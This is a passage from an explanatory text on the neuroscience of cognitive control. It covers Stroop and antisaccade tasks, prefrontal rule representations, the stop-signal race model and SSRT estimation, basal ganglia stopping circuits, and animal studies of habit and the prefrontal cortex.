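If the prefrontal cortex provides the task signal, damage to it should make colour naming in the Stroop task particularly difficult. Miller and Cohen cite several studies in which patients with frontal damage did struggle with it, especially when the instructions changed often. The patients also had trouble with the Wisconsin card sorting task, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and the rule changes periodically. They learned the first rule with little difficulty but did not adapt when it changed.

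The effect of changing instructions fits the theory well, because each change requires a different task signal, but it also fits a system that suppresses the irrelevant response, which would need a new target after every change. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Kaplan and colleagues in which a separate prefrontal module inhibits automatic responses. When the simulated inhibition was weak and error signals were more likely, the model made more errors and had longer delays, much like patients with prefrontal damage. Models with a task signal have also reproduced the performance of frontal patients, so patients' difficulty with conflict can't settle which kind of model is right.

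Performance without conflict might be more revealing. In the 1990 model, a weaker task signal slows colour naming even for a row of Xs, because the colour pathway gets less support. In the toy example, the colour unit drops from 0.92 to 0.18 with or without a word. A patient who had lost only the ability to suppress words should name the colour of Xs as easily as before. The comparison is difficult in practice, since brain damage can slow people down for many other reasons.

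In the *antisaccade task*, a target suddenly appears on one side and the participant has to look to the opposite side. People look at the target automatically, without having to learn to. Miller and Cohen argue that the prefrontal cortex is needed when a goal has to prevail over a stronger response, but is not critical for turning towards an unexpected movement. On this view, frontal damage should leave people able to look at the target but make it harder to look away. An inhibitory account predicts the same pattern, because a patient who can't suppress the automatic glance will also look at the target.

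Timing makes the antisaccade task a harder case for biased competition than the Stroop task, because support for looking away must take effect before the eyes move toward the target. The participant knows the rule in advance, so the task signal can be in place before the target appears, but the brain may also need to delay the eyes. It could suppress the glance at the target, or it could raise the threshold of evidence for any eye movement, which would give the weaker response time to catch up without specifically suppressing the automatic one. To show that the brain specifically inhibits the glance, an experimenter would need to find less activity for that movement before activity for the opposite movement had begun to compete with it.

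### Neurons that represent rules

Recordings from monkeys provide better evidence for a task signal. In a 1998 experiment by Asaad and colleagues, which Miller and Cohen review, monkeys learned to look left after one object and right after another, and the pairing changed between blocks of trials. The largest group, 44% of the neurons recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex, responded to particular combinations of object and direction. For example, a neuron might fire strongly when object A meant "look left", but not when A meant "look right" or when object B meant "look left". Few neurons responded to an object or a direction alone.

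In a later experiment, Asaad and colleagues had monkeys use the same objects and eye movements under three different rules, and the activity of more than half of the neurons depended on the rule. Prefrontal neurons can also keep a representation active through distractions, which easily disrupt similar activity in visual areas. A task signal has to both represent the rule and outlast interruptions.

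Experiments that interfere with the prefrontal cortex matter more than these recordings, which don't show that the activity affects other parts of the brain. When researchers temporarily deactivated the lateral prefrontal cortex, neurons in visual areas responded less to a task-relevant cue. We would expect this if the prefrontal cortex supports relevant information. If it only suppressed irrelevant information, the most obvious result would be a stronger response to distractors.

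In 1999, Tomita and colleagues cut the connection between the visual areas of monkeys' two hemispheres but left the prefrontal areas connected. They then showed one hemisphere a cue, and the monkeys had to recall the object paired with it. After a delay, the activity of neurons in the other hemisphere's visual cortex reflected the recalled object. When the experimenters also cut the prefrontal connection, this activity disappeared and the monkeys performed worse. So signals from the prefrontal cortex can activate a representation elsewhere in the brain without direct sensory input. However, the monkeys were recalling pictures rather than overriding a habit, so the experiment is stronger evidence that this mechanism exists than that it helps override habits.

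### Habit and control in the same brain activity

The model separates habit, which lies in the connections, from control, which lies in the task signal. Huang, Ritz and Jiang (2026), in *Adaptive behavior is guided by integrated representations of controlled and non-controlled information*, tested whether brain activity separates them as clearly. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people who pressed one of four keys in response to the colour of words.

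The experimenters put the colours into two pairs, such as red with blue and yellow with green, and each word appeared only in the colours of its own pair. The word matched the ink on 75% of trials in one pair and on 25% in the other. Participants could learn that a particular ink colour usually came with a conflicting word, so they needed to concentrate on the colour. Huang and colleagues call this a *stimulus–control association* and treat it as controlled information. Participants could also learn which key usually went with a word. If BLUE mostly appeared in red, for example, the word could come to trigger the key for red. Huang and colleagues treat this *stimulus–response association* as non-controlled.

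Both kinds of learning reduce interference when conflict is common, so reaction times can't distinguish them. Huang and colleagues therefore switched the percentages twice during the experiment and trained classifiers to recognise each association from brain activity. Each classifier finds the patterns of activity that best distinguish the conditions, and these patterns make up a *subspace*. Each association was easier to recognise in its own subspace, so the two didn't consist of exactly the same information. But the classifiers still performed better than chance in the other association's subspace, which means that the subspaces partly overlapped.

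Both associations were detectable from about 250 to 700 milliseconds after the word appeared. On trials where one was strong, the other tended to be strong too, and people generally responded faster when either was stronger. Huang and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the brain combines controlled and non-controlled information in a single representation of the task.

The overlap is less striking because the subspaces shared information about the colour, the word and the pair they belonged to. Huang and colleagues found no sign that they shared information about how often the word and ink matched, which determines how much control a person needs. Both associations might also be stronger on some trials because the participant was more alert. A strong habit mostly helped, since the key that usually went with a word was correct on 75% of trials.

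The long blocks of trials are another concern, because slow changes in the recordings might help a classifier tell the conditions apart. Huang and colleagues found no evidence of this in their checks but recommend a different design for future experiments. When they aligned the recordings to the response instead of the appearance of the word, the relation between association strength and speed was no longer statistically significant. The findings count against a simple picture in which control increases as habit weakens, but they don't establish whether the brain suppresses the habit on trials where it is wrong.

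### Does control need a separate inhibitory process?

Miller and Cohen think a weaker response can beat a stronger habit without the prefrontal cortex directly suppressing the habit. In their theory, attention is the effect of prefrontal support on the information that receives it, and inhibition is the resulting effect on competing information. The two responses in the Stroop task inhibit each other locally, so strengthening one weakens the other. Some researchers had assigned inhibition to the orbitofrontal cortex because damage there often leads to inappropriate social or emotional behaviour. Miller and Cohen suggest that this region supports alternatives to the strong immediate reactions that food, threats and other people tend to provoke, which would make it appear to specialise in inhibition.

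Kaplan and colleagues' model instead gives the prefrontal cortex a separate inhibitory module. In their 1990 paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether attention mainly excites the relevant pathway or inhibits the irrelevant one, and suspected it does some of both. They used a purely excitatory signal because it was simpler. The LibreTexts chapter *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* describes control as exciting the weaker pathway, while Prabhakaran and colleagues describe the same model as strengthening one pathway and reducing activity in the other.

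The model also includes a mechanism that closely resembles inhibition. A conflicting word sometimes interferes more than twice as much when it is printed in coloured ink as when the word and the colour are in separate places. To match such differences, Cohen and colleagues varied the resting bias of the irrelevant pathway between −4.0 and −4.9 across experiments. In the toy example, changing the word's bias from −4 to −4.9 reduces its activation from 0.73 to 0.52, while the supported colour unit can stay at 0.92. One could call this better filtering, but a proponent of inhibition could fairly call it suppression of the word.

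Someone who saw only the correct answer and a modest delay could not easily tell whether the brain had supported the colour unit or suppressed the word unit. Suppose that, instead of adding 4 to the colour unit, the brain subtracts 4 from the word unit. The word unit then falls to 0.05 and the colour unit stays at 0.18, so the colour wins by about 0.13, compared with 0.19 with support.

The two methods affect the habit's own pathway differently. With support alone, the word unit remains at 0.73, so a matching word should still help and a conflicting word should still interfere. With strong suppression, both effects should nearly disappear. Both persist in real Stroop experiments, which rules out complete suppression of the word but not partial suppression.

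Better evidence would come from measuring the two pathways separately. In brain scans, Ritz and Shenhav found that a region of the parietal cortex, the intraparietal sulcus, encodes information about a target and a distractor in independent patterns of activity, so researchers could in principle see whether control increases the target's pattern, reduces the distractor's, or does both. To demonstrate a separate inhibitory process, they would have to show that activity in the habit's pathway is lower than when the person has no conflicting goal, and that support for the alternative can't account for the drop, since local competition also reduces the habitual response's activity. The evidence would be stronger still if disrupting the source of the inhibition released the habit but left that support intact.

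Biased competition is hardest to apply when there is no alternative response to strengthen. Bringing a colour or a destination to mind can strengthen the action that goes with it, but a driver who only has to stop turning the wheel has no other turn to strengthen.

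## How is an action cancelled once it has begun?

A cancelled action is hard to measure because, unlike a completed key press, it has no response time. Psychologists get around this with the *stop-signal task*. On most trials, participants see a go stimulus, such as an arrow, and press the left or right key as quickly as they can. On a minority of trials, a stop signal, such as a tone, follows the arrow after a short delay, and they try not to press anything. They usually succeed if the signal comes soon after the arrow and fail if it comes just before they would have pressed.

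### A race between going and stopping

In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan described performance in this task as a race between two independent processes. The arrow starts a go process and the tone starts a stop process. If the stop process finishes first, the person doesn't respond; otherwise, they press the key despite the tone.

Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, begin with a simple version in which stopping always takes the same time, the *stop-signal reaction time* (SSRT). If the tone comes after a stop-signal delay (SSD), the stop process finishes SSD + SSRT milliseconds after the arrow. The person responds whenever the go process takes less time than that:

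P(respond at this delay) = P(*T*<sub>go</sub> < SSD + SSRT)

Here *T*<sub>go</sub> is the time the go process takes, which varies from trial to trial. The experimenter can't observe it on trials where the person stopped, but the model assumes that the tone doesn't affect the go process, so response times on ordinary go trials show how *T*<sub>go</sub> varies. The experimenter also sets the delay and counts the responses, so SSRT is the only unknown.

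Suppose that people respond on 40% of stop trials when the delay is 250 milliseconds. According to the model, the fastest 40% of go processes finish before the stop process. If the 40th percentile of all go times is 470 milliseconds, the stop process must have finished about 470 milliseconds after the arrow appeared. It started 250 milliseconds after the arrow, so the estimated SSRT is 470 − 250 = 220 milliseconds.

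The percentage of failed stops is a poor measure of how well a person can stop, because it also depends on how fast the person responds. In the following invented example, Dana and Eli both have an SSRT of 220 milliseconds, but Eli's go responses are all 100 milliseconds slower than Dana's.

| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes at | Dana responds on | Eli responds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 370 ms | 10% of trials | 1% of trials |
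| 250 ms | 470 ms | 40% | 10% |
| 350 ms | 570 ms | 75% | 40% |
| 450 ms | 670 ms | 92% | 75% |

At a stop-signal delay of 250 milliseconds, Dana's failure rate is four times Eli's, although they stop equally fast. People can also slow down on purpose. Matzke and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment by Lappin and Eriksen in which participants delayed their responses, which kept their failure rate constant as the stop signal came later.

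In reality, stopping times vary too. The full model therefore considers every moment *t* at which the go process might finish and multiplies the probability that it finishes then by the probability that the stop process has not yet finished:

P(respond at this delay) = ∫ *f*<sub>go</sub>(*t*) × [1 − *F*<sub>stop</sub>(*t* − SSD)] d*t*

The function *f*<sub>go</sub> is the distribution of how long the go process takes, and *F*<sub>stop</sub> is the probability that the stop process has finished by a given time after the signal. The same reasoning underlies Hardwick and colleagues' model of habitual errors, in which the old response appears if it is ready and the correct one isn't.

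The race model works for any distribution of go and stop times, which is one reason so many fields have adopted it. But as Matzke and colleagues acknowledge, it can describe differences in stopping but not explain them, because it doesn't specify what the stop process consists of.

### When the estimate is trustworthy

The calculation depends on *context independence*, the assumption that the go process takes the same time whether or not a stop signal follows. The model also assumes *stochastic independence*, which means that the speed of the go process on a given trial doesn't predict the speed of the stop process on that trial. Under this assumption, a change in the task can still affect both processes. For example, a harder go task may also slow stopping.

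In *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019) make 12 recommendations, several of which discourage participants from waiting for the stop signal. They advise experimenters to use a signal that is easy to notice, present it on about 25% of trials and tell participants not to wait for it. A computer should lengthen the delay before the signal after each successful stop and shorten it after each failure, often by 50 milliseconds, so that participants manage to stop on about half of the stop trials. The researchers recommend at least 50 stop trials per person for comparing groups, but warn that 50 may not be enough to measure an individual.

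The guide also recommends a go task with two possible responses. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026) explain in *Has stopping stopped making sense?* that healthy young adults can respond to a single expected stimulus with a key press in 200 to 230 milliseconds, but their muscle activity starts to fall only about 160 milliseconds after a stop signal. With only one possible response, the stop signal would therefore have to follow the go stimulus almost immediately, and participants would be tempted to slow down. Choosing between two keys takes longer, which gives participants more time to stop.

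Researchers should not calculate a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) for anyone who responds on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials, or whose responses on failed stop trials are slower on average than their go responses. In the race model, only the faster go processes finish before the stop process, so data with slower responses on failed stop trials violate the model's assumptions.

The method in the worked example is called the integration method, and the guide recommends it over subtracting the average delay from the average go time. Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025), in *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, report an average go time of 430 milliseconds and an average delay of 194, so subtraction would give an SSRT of 236. The integration method gave 217. We would expect subtraction to give the higher figure if some go responses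 were very slow, because these raise the average but have little effect on the middle of the distribution.

Sometimes the stop process doesn't start at all. People occasionally respond even when the stop signal appears with the go stimulus, although the stop process should then win easily. These *trigger failures* lengthen the estimated SSRT, so a person whose attention lapses can appear slow to stop. Weber and colleagues describe research that estimated the distribution of stopping times in children with ADHD. The children were no slower than others in the main part of the distribution but had a longer tail of slow times, which suggests lapses of attention rather than slow cancelling.

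### When the two processes interfere

Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, tested context independence with data from 675 people and 25 experimental conditions. They compared the response time on each failed stop with that on the go trial just before it, so that gradual changes in a person's speed would not distort the result. Under the race model, responses on failed stops must be faster, especially at short delays, but at delays below 200 milliseconds they were slower on average. The stop signal seems to have slowed the go process without stopping it, which is inconsistent with the model.

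This slowing was statistically clear when Bissett and colleagues analysed all 25 conditions together, but only six showed it reliably on their own. They had few failed stops to analyse at short delays, because people usually manage to stop when the signal comes early.

The problem could affect much research. In the conditions where a computer adjusted the delay, 53% of stop trials had delays of 200 milliseconds or less. When Bissett and colleagues left out delays below 200 milliseconds, the estimated SSRT became shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. People had appeared to stop faster when 40% of trials had a stop signal than when 20% did, but this was true only of people whose delays were mostly short.

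The slow failed stops are much harder to reconcile with the race model than the shorter SSRT estimates are. Matzke and colleagues point out that SSRT estimates fall at longer delays even if going and stopping are independent. When the signal comes late, only unusually fast stop processes can win, so the estimate drops below the true average. Leaving out short delays could therefore shorten the estimate even if independence holds.

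Other data suggest that severe violations occur but are far from universal. According to *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* (2021), 524 of 8,464 participants (6.2%) in a large study of adolescent brain development were slower on failed stops than on go trials. This test misses milder violations. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023) reports an experiment in which four checks found no violation and people did stop faster when stop signals were frequent. Its easy go task, in which arrows corresponded to the arrow keys, may explain the difference.

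Violations tended to be larger when people had to stop for one signal and ignore another. This fits Verbruggen and Logan's conclusion in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (2015) that going and stopping compete for limited processing capacity in such tasks. A person who is still working out what a signal means may have less capacity left for the response.

Bissett and colleagues' simulations leave open how much researchers need to change their methods. If only short delays cause interference, perhaps because two stimuli in quick succession are hard to tell apart, researchers could exclude those trials. But the stop process might also vary in strength at every delay, and a weak one might slow the go process without halting it. The slowing would be most visible at short delays because the weak stop process has more time to act. Then excluding trials would not help, and even the 220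 milliseconds in the worked example, which comes from a 250-millisecond delay, would need a different model.

### From the signal to the muscle

An SSRT of about 220 milliseconds covers everything from noticing the stop signal to preventing the key press. Many researchers think this process begins in two frontal regions. The *right inferior frontal cortex* is the lower, outer part of the right frontal lobe, and the *pre-supplementary motor area* lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, in front of areas more closely connected with movement. Both are more active during stopping, and their activity correlates with SSRT.

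The frontal cortex can influence movement through the basal ganglia. At rest, the basal ganglia hold back movement by inhibiting the thalamus, which sends signals to the motor cortex. To start an action, the brain reduces this inhibition. The subthalamic nucleus can act as a brake by increasing the inhibition again.

Weber and colleagues describe two routes by which the cortex could apply this brake. The *indirect pathway* passes through several connections in the basal ganglia. The *hyperdirect pathway* runs straight from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus and should be faster because it has fewer connections.

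Brain scans provide some support for this account. *A supramodal role of the basal ganglia in memory and motor inhibition* (2018) combined 39 stop-signal studies and found consistent activity in the right striatum and in the subthalamic nucleus on both sides. The subthalamic clusters were small, though, and their signal might have come from neighbouring structures.

Electrodes inside the brain give better timing. *Cortico-subcortical β burst dynamics underlying movement cancellation in humans* (2021) examined *beta bursts*, brief periods of rhythmic activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. Between the stop signal and the SSRT, the subthalamic nucleus and thalamus produced more bursts on successful stops than on failed ones. People also stopped more often when the first burst came early, as we would expect if the bursts were part of a stopping process that races against the movement.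 Some brain scans show more subthalamic activity on failed stops, but scans are slow and may be picking up the nucleus's response to errors.

Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues measured the end of the sequence more directly by reanalysing muscle recordings from 17 people who pressed keys with the index or little finger. On 70% of successful stops, the finger muscles had begun to contract before the person cancelled the press, so the researchers could time the cancellation on individual trials instead of inferring it from the race model. The table combines these people's average times with the subthalamic recordings they cite from other experiments.

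| Time after the stop signal | Event |
|---|---|
| About 130–170 ms | Activity in the subthalamic nucleus peaks, in people and monkeys |
| By 140 ms | Muscles that have no part in the task become harder to activate |
| 155 ms | Activity in the finger muscles starts to fall |
| 177 ms | The motor cortex stops sending the command (estimated) |
| 201 ms | Activity in the finger muscles ends |
| 217 ms | Estimated SSRT |

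A command takes about 23 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the finger. The cortex must therefore have started to reduce its command about 132 milliseconds after the signal, which leaves very little time for the earlier steps. A peak in subthalamic activity at 170 milliseconds would come too late to start this reduction, although the activity may begin to rise early enough.

Experimenters detect the effect on uninvolved muscles with *transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS), which uses a magnetic pulse to stimulate the brain through the skull. A pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and a larger twitch means the cortex can activate that muscle more readily. After a stop signal, the twitch is smaller even in a muscle that the person isn't using. This *global suppression* suggests that the brain inhibits much of the motor system, not just the unwanted key press.

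There is causal evidence that the subthalamic nucleus contributes to this suppression. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues studied people with Parkinson's disease who already had electrodes in the nucleus. When these patients stopped themselves from speaking, a hand muscle became harder to activate, except when electrical stimulation disrupted the nucleus.

### How late can someone stop?

Matzke and colleagues recount that in 1948 Vince found people unable to stop if the stop signal came more than 50 milliseconds after the go stimulus. Under the race model, they may have failed because the stop process started too late to finish before the go process, so the result does not necessarily mean that an action becomes unstoppable almost as soon as it starts.

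An action probably has a final *ballistic* part, which runs to completion once it begins. Matzke and colleagues think this part is very short and starts very late. The finger recordings support this view, because muscle activity on successful stops reached an average of 43% of its usual peak without producing a key press. The point of no return for a key press therefore comes after the muscle has started to contract.

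In a longer movement, the point of no return can come later still. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues asked 20 other people to move a computer mouse about 10 centimetres towards one of two targets. The cursor had already left its starting square on about half of the stop trials, but people failed to interrupt the movement on only 2.8% of all stop trials.

A moving arm has momentum, so stopping it takes more than cutting off the command. On 93% of the trials where the movement had begun, the opposing shoulder muscle became active and slowed the arm, on average 195 milliseconds after the signal. Global suppression had ended by about 200 milliseconds on these trials, but it lasted until at least 300 milliseconds when the arm had not moved. The timing suggests that the brain lifts global suppression when it needs other muscles to stop the limb. Similarly, a driver who has begun to turn the wheel may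 have to use other muscles to stop the turn.

The reaching task also provided an independent check on the race model. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues found that interrupted movements stopped accelerating an average of 272 milliseconds after the stop signal. The race model gave an SSRT of 264 milliseconds, and people with longer SSRTs tended to stop accelerating later (*r* = 0.70). The average stop-signal delay in this task was 253 milliseconds, above the range where Bissett and colleagues found severe violations, so the agreement doesn't show that the estimate is accurate at short delays.

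### One stage or two?

Global suppression might be enough to cancel an action, or it might only delay the action until a more selective process can cancel it. *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* (Tatz, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage model in which any striking event triggers a fast *pause* that suppresses the motor system broadly. A slower *cancel* process then suppresses the particular action the person no longer wants. Supporters of the model usually attribute the pause to the hyperdirect pathway and the cancelling to the indirect pathway.

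The model comes from experiments with rodents. Their subthalamic nucleus responded within about 15 milliseconds of a stop cue, long before they stopped moving, so something else seemed necessary to stop the movement. According to Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues, this early response doesn't appear in people or monkeys, whose subthalamic activity comes much closer to the moment of stopping.

Recordings of beta bursts in people nevertheless show two steps. *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements* (2026) reports that bursts in the subthalamic nucleus became less frequent as people prepared to respond. Any salient signal quickly brought the bursts back to their resting rate. If people had to continue with a response, the bursts then became less frequent again, but if they had to stop everything, the bursts became more frequent than at rest and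 stayed that way.

This is good evidence that the brain first reacts to the signal in a general way and then adjusts to what the signal means, but weaker evidence that the second step cancels the action. The sustained bursts might prevent a response from restarting after the brain has cancelled it, and the article itself suggests that they suppress any remaining activation.

Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a separate cancelling stage would come too late to silence the muscles. Some researchers had linked this stage to the P3, a wave in scalp recordings that appears around the SSRT. But the finger muscles fell silent 17 milliseconds before the SSRT on average, and in the reaching task the muscle that moves the arm fell silent 97 milliseconds before it when people stopped without moving.

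Some trials didn't fit the averages. In the finger experiment, muscle activity outlasted the estimated SSRT on 36% of the successful stops in which the muscle had become active. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues reply that they had only one SSRT per person to compare with muscle times that varied from trial to trial. A more basic limitation is that TMS measured suppression in muscles people weren't using. This method detects a brake on the whole motor system, but not a process that affects only the cancelled movement. Muscle activity and global suppression also change at about the same time, but this doesn't prove that one is sufficient to cause the other.

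Direct evidence for a selective process is scarce, however. Tatz and colleagues support research into the two-stage model but acknowledge that researchers have found few if any signs of the cancel process in the motor system. Weber and colleagues conclude that muscle recordings mostly point to one mechanism, with possible exceptions under some conditions. A single fast brake explains the observations well for a simple key press. A second stage seems more useful when someone has to stop one movement and continue another, because a brake on everything would interrupt both.

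### A brake or a detector?

Researchers also disagree about how the sequence starts. Adam Aron, Trevor Robbins and Russell Poldrack have argued that the right inferior frontal cortex and the regions it connects to act as a brake on responses. Adam Hampshire and David Sharp dispute that any frontal region specialises in stopping. They argue that the right inferior frontal cortex belongs to networks that respond to important events and help with many kinds of task.

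Some of the best-known evidence for a brake comes from a 2006 TMS experiment by Christopher Chambers and colleagues. When they temporarily disrupted part of the right inferior frontal cortex, people found it harder to stop an action they had initiated but could still carry out responses as well as before. Weber and colleagues report that in later experiments, stimulating the frontal regions associated with stopping also slowed stopping without affecting how quickly people started to act.

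These experiments establish that the region contributes to stopping, but not how. If it detects important signals, disrupting it would make people slower to notice the tone and therefore slower to stop. Their responses to the arrow could remain normal because they expect an arrow on every trial. In their paper on control homunculi, Verbruggen and colleagues similarly note that SSRT includes the time people need to detect the signal and select the stopping response. They cite computer modelling of eye movements in which most experimental manipulations changed perception rather than inhibition.

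Hampshire and colleagues tried to separate detecting the signal from stopping in a 2010 brain-scanning experiment. They kept the stimuli of the stop-signal task but varied what people had to do when the signal appeared. The right inferior frontal cortex became active whether people had to stop, respond or do nothing visible, which is difficult to explain if the region is active only when someone cancels an action. But someone who thinks this region acts as a brake could reply that any unexpected signal briefly triggers it, as the pause-then-cancel model proposes, even when the person doesn't need to stop.

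An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by disrupting the region while people respond to the same signal in different ways. If the region detects the signal, people should have trouble stopping and also be slower to respond to the signal by pressing an extra key. If the region only applies a brake, they should have trouble only with stopping. The recent recordings from muscles and the subthalamic nucleus can't distinguish the accounts, because either a detector or a brake could start the recorded events.

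The emphasis on the right side may be too strong as well. *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition* (2008) bases its claim for the left hemisphere on patients' performance in a go/no-go task. In this task, each stimulus signals whether to respond, so people can hold an action back before it begins. The article distinguishes this *restraint* from the *cancellation* of an action under way, and the two may depend on partly different regions. The result therefore doesn't contradict the TMS evidence, but it weakens the case for treating the right inferior frontal cortex as the brain's only centre for inhibition.

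### Cancelling an instruction or a habit

In most stop-signal experiments, participants cancel a key press that the experimenter asked for a few minutes earlier. They press the key because they intend to follow the instructions. Frequent go trials make the response quick and tempting, but not habitual. By contrast, the driver on her way home makes a turn that she no longer intends to make.

The driver also hears no tone when she passes the junction for the fish store. She has to notice for herself that she is going the wrong way, and SSRT doesn't include the time this takes because it is measured from the moment the experimenter presents the signal. A driver with an excellent SSRT could therefore still drive all the way home without noticing her mistake.

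In the race model, a habit could become harder to cancel if practice makes the old response ready sooner, as Hardwick and colleagues suggest. The go process would then win more races even if the stop process were as fast as before, just as Dana fails more often than Eli. But Du and Haith's results are a reason not to assume that well-established habits behave like newly learned key presses. The brain may also hold habits back by other routes, such as connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum, which could weaken a habitual response before any movement starts.

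## What does the brain do when a habit is held back?

Damage to different parts of the striatum has different effects on habits in rats. In 2004, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar solution, on a schedule that tends to produce habits, and then paired the sugar with illness. In a later test, healthy rats kept pressing, and so did rats with damage to the *dorsomedial striatum*, its upper inner part. Rats with damage to the *dorsolateral striatum*, its upper outer part, pressed less, which suggests that their behaviour still depended on how much they wanted the sugar.

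The following year, Yin and colleagues reported the reverse. Rats with damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, even after training that leaves healthy rats sensitive to devaluation.

A single general impairment can't easily produce both results. A rat that presses less after brain damage may be less active overall, and a rat that keeps pressing may not have learned that the food is bad, but these would be different impairments. Researchers therefore link the dorsomedial striatum (roughly the human caudate) to goal-directed action and the dorsolateral striatum (roughly the putamen) to habit.

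The dorsolateral striatum helps hold actions back as well as produce habits. In *The Role of Striatum in Controlling Waiting during Reactive and Self-Timed Behaviors*, damage to this region caused a lasting increase in premature responses, whether animals had to wait for a signal or time the wait themselves. Neurons in the motor cortex showed similar activity during waiting, but damage there slowed the animals' responses and did not cause a lasting increase in premature ones. Two regions can therefore show similar activity but play different roles.

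Researchers also use the term "stimulus–response" for behaviour that may not be habitual. *Acquisition of auditory discrimination mediated by different processes through two distinct circuits*, for example, reports how often a rat that has just pressed the correct lever switches to the other one when the cue changes. Healthy rats switched more often as they learned. But a rat can follow a cue because it wants the reward, so this measure can't replace a devaluation test.

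### Silencing the infralimbic cortex

The rats with dorsolateral damage in Yin and colleagues' study may never have formed a habit, so the result can't show what happens when an animal holds back an existing habit. In 2012, Kyle Smith, Ann Graybiel and colleagues came closer by silencing the *infralimbic cortex*, a small region in the rat's medial prefrontal cortex. They used *optogenetics*, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off.

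Rats ran through a T-shaped maze with chocolate milk in one arm and sugar solution in the other, and a cue signalled which way to turn. After long training, the experimenters paired one of the drinks with nausea. The rats still ran to that drink when the cue signalled its arm, which suggests that the run had become a habit. The experimenters then silenced the infralimbic cortex during the runs, which lasted about three seconds each. The rats stopped running to the unwanted drink within three trials on average, and some stopped on the first.

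Over the following weeks, the rats settled into a new routine of avoiding the unwanted drink. When the experimenters silenced the same region again, the rats went back to the old routine, within two trials on average. The old habit had evidently survived weeks without use. Because the second silencing sent the rats back towards a drink they had learned to dislike, it is hard to say that silencing the infralimbic cortex simply makes rats goal-directed. It seems to have disrupted whichever routine the rats were following at the time.

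*The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026) cites a related experiment in which researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex immediately after each lever press. The rats' pressing again depended on whether it earned the reward. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that rats need this region to perform a habit. They don't establish that a rat reduces its own infralimbic activity when it holds back a habit without laser silencing.

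### Prefrontal regions that favour the old response

Smith and colleagues found that silencing part of the prefrontal cortex made behaviour less habitual, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex does more than oppose habits. Two mouse studies from 2026 also link prefrontal regions with sticking to an old response.

Emory News' *How mice learn to think out of the box* (2026) describes the first, by Kai Lu, Robert Liu and colleagues. Female mice retrieve pups that have strayed from the nest, and they tend to search first where they last found one. The researchers placed 12 mice, one at a time, at the base of a T-shaped maze and played a sound on the side where they would deliver a pup. Half of the mice had learned to follow the sound by the fourth day, and all had by the eighth.

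In other mice, the researchers silenced the medial prefrontal cortex. Most of these mice learned to follow the sound in two or three days, although the researchers had expected them to keep choosing more or less at random. When the researchers restored activity in the region, the mice went back to searching where they had last found a pup. Silencing the auditory cortex instead made learning worse, so the benefit didn't come from silencing brain tissue in general.

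Liu concludes that the prefrontal cortex can block a better strategy. A simpler explanation is that the old strategy depends on remembering where the last pup was. If silencing the prefrontal cortex disrupts that memory, the mouse has little except the sound to guide it and may learn to use it sooner. This would fit *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review that links the medial prefrontal cortex with choices based on past outcomes and the orbitofrontal cortex with choices based on cues.

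The old strategy is also not much like a habit. A mouse using it changes arms when the location of the last pup changes, whereas a habitual response stays the same as long as the cue does. The strategy probably comes partly from evolution. The experiment studied how mice give up a default strategy, and giving up an overtrained response may not work the same way.

In the second study, *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice turned a wheel left or right after a sound. The more rewarding direction changed from one block of trials to the next. The mice often repeated a choice when the other would have earned more, although they were also faster when they repeated a choice. Almost all the neurons whose activity correlated with this repetition were in the front part of the secondary motor cortex, and silencing this area with light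 during the choice made the mice repeat themselves less. This repetition resembles a habit more closely than the search for pups does, but an animal can also repeat a choice because it hasn't yet learned that the odds have changed.

Animals with the same habit can perform it at different rates. Nozomi Asaoka, Diane Pagano and Yasunori Hayashi trained mice in two stages to shift them from goal-directed to habitual behaviour. According to Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026), some of the mice then kept responding as often as before, while others responded less. *Dissociable roles of prefrontal plasticity in decision making strategy and execution*, the preprint of the study, notes that a steady rate is puzzling because the animal's motivation has declined by then, so something else must maintain the rate. Asaoka and colleagues conclude that changes in prefrontal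 circuits play separate roles in the shift to habit and in the amount of habitual behaviour.

If a treatment makes an animal press a lever less, the animal may have become goal-directed again, or it may be just as habitual but less active. Experimenters need a devaluation test to tell these apart.

### From the prefrontal cortex to the caudate in monkeys

These findings are consistent with Miller and Cohen's theory that the prefrontal cortex supports a weaker response when it competes with a habit. The term "prefrontal cortex" covers many areas, and primates have some that rodents may lack. *Chemogenetic inactivation reveals the inhibitory control function of the prefronto-striatal pathway* (Oguchi, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021) notes that nobody has found a rodent counterpart of the lateral prefrontal cortex, where many monkey neurons represent task rules.

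Oguchi and colleagues tested the signals this area sends to the caudate. They injected viruses into the brains of two macaques so that only the lateral prefrontal neurons that connect to the caudate would carry an artificial receptor. A drug could then silence those neurons without silencing their neighbours.

The monkeys had to keep their eyes on a central point while a cue flashed on the left or right. They waited about a second, until the point disappeared, and then looked to where the cue had been. Looking to one side earned them 0.4 millilitres of water, and looking to the other earned only 0.1. The monkeys had to repeat any trial they failed, so they couldn't skip the ones with the smaller reward.

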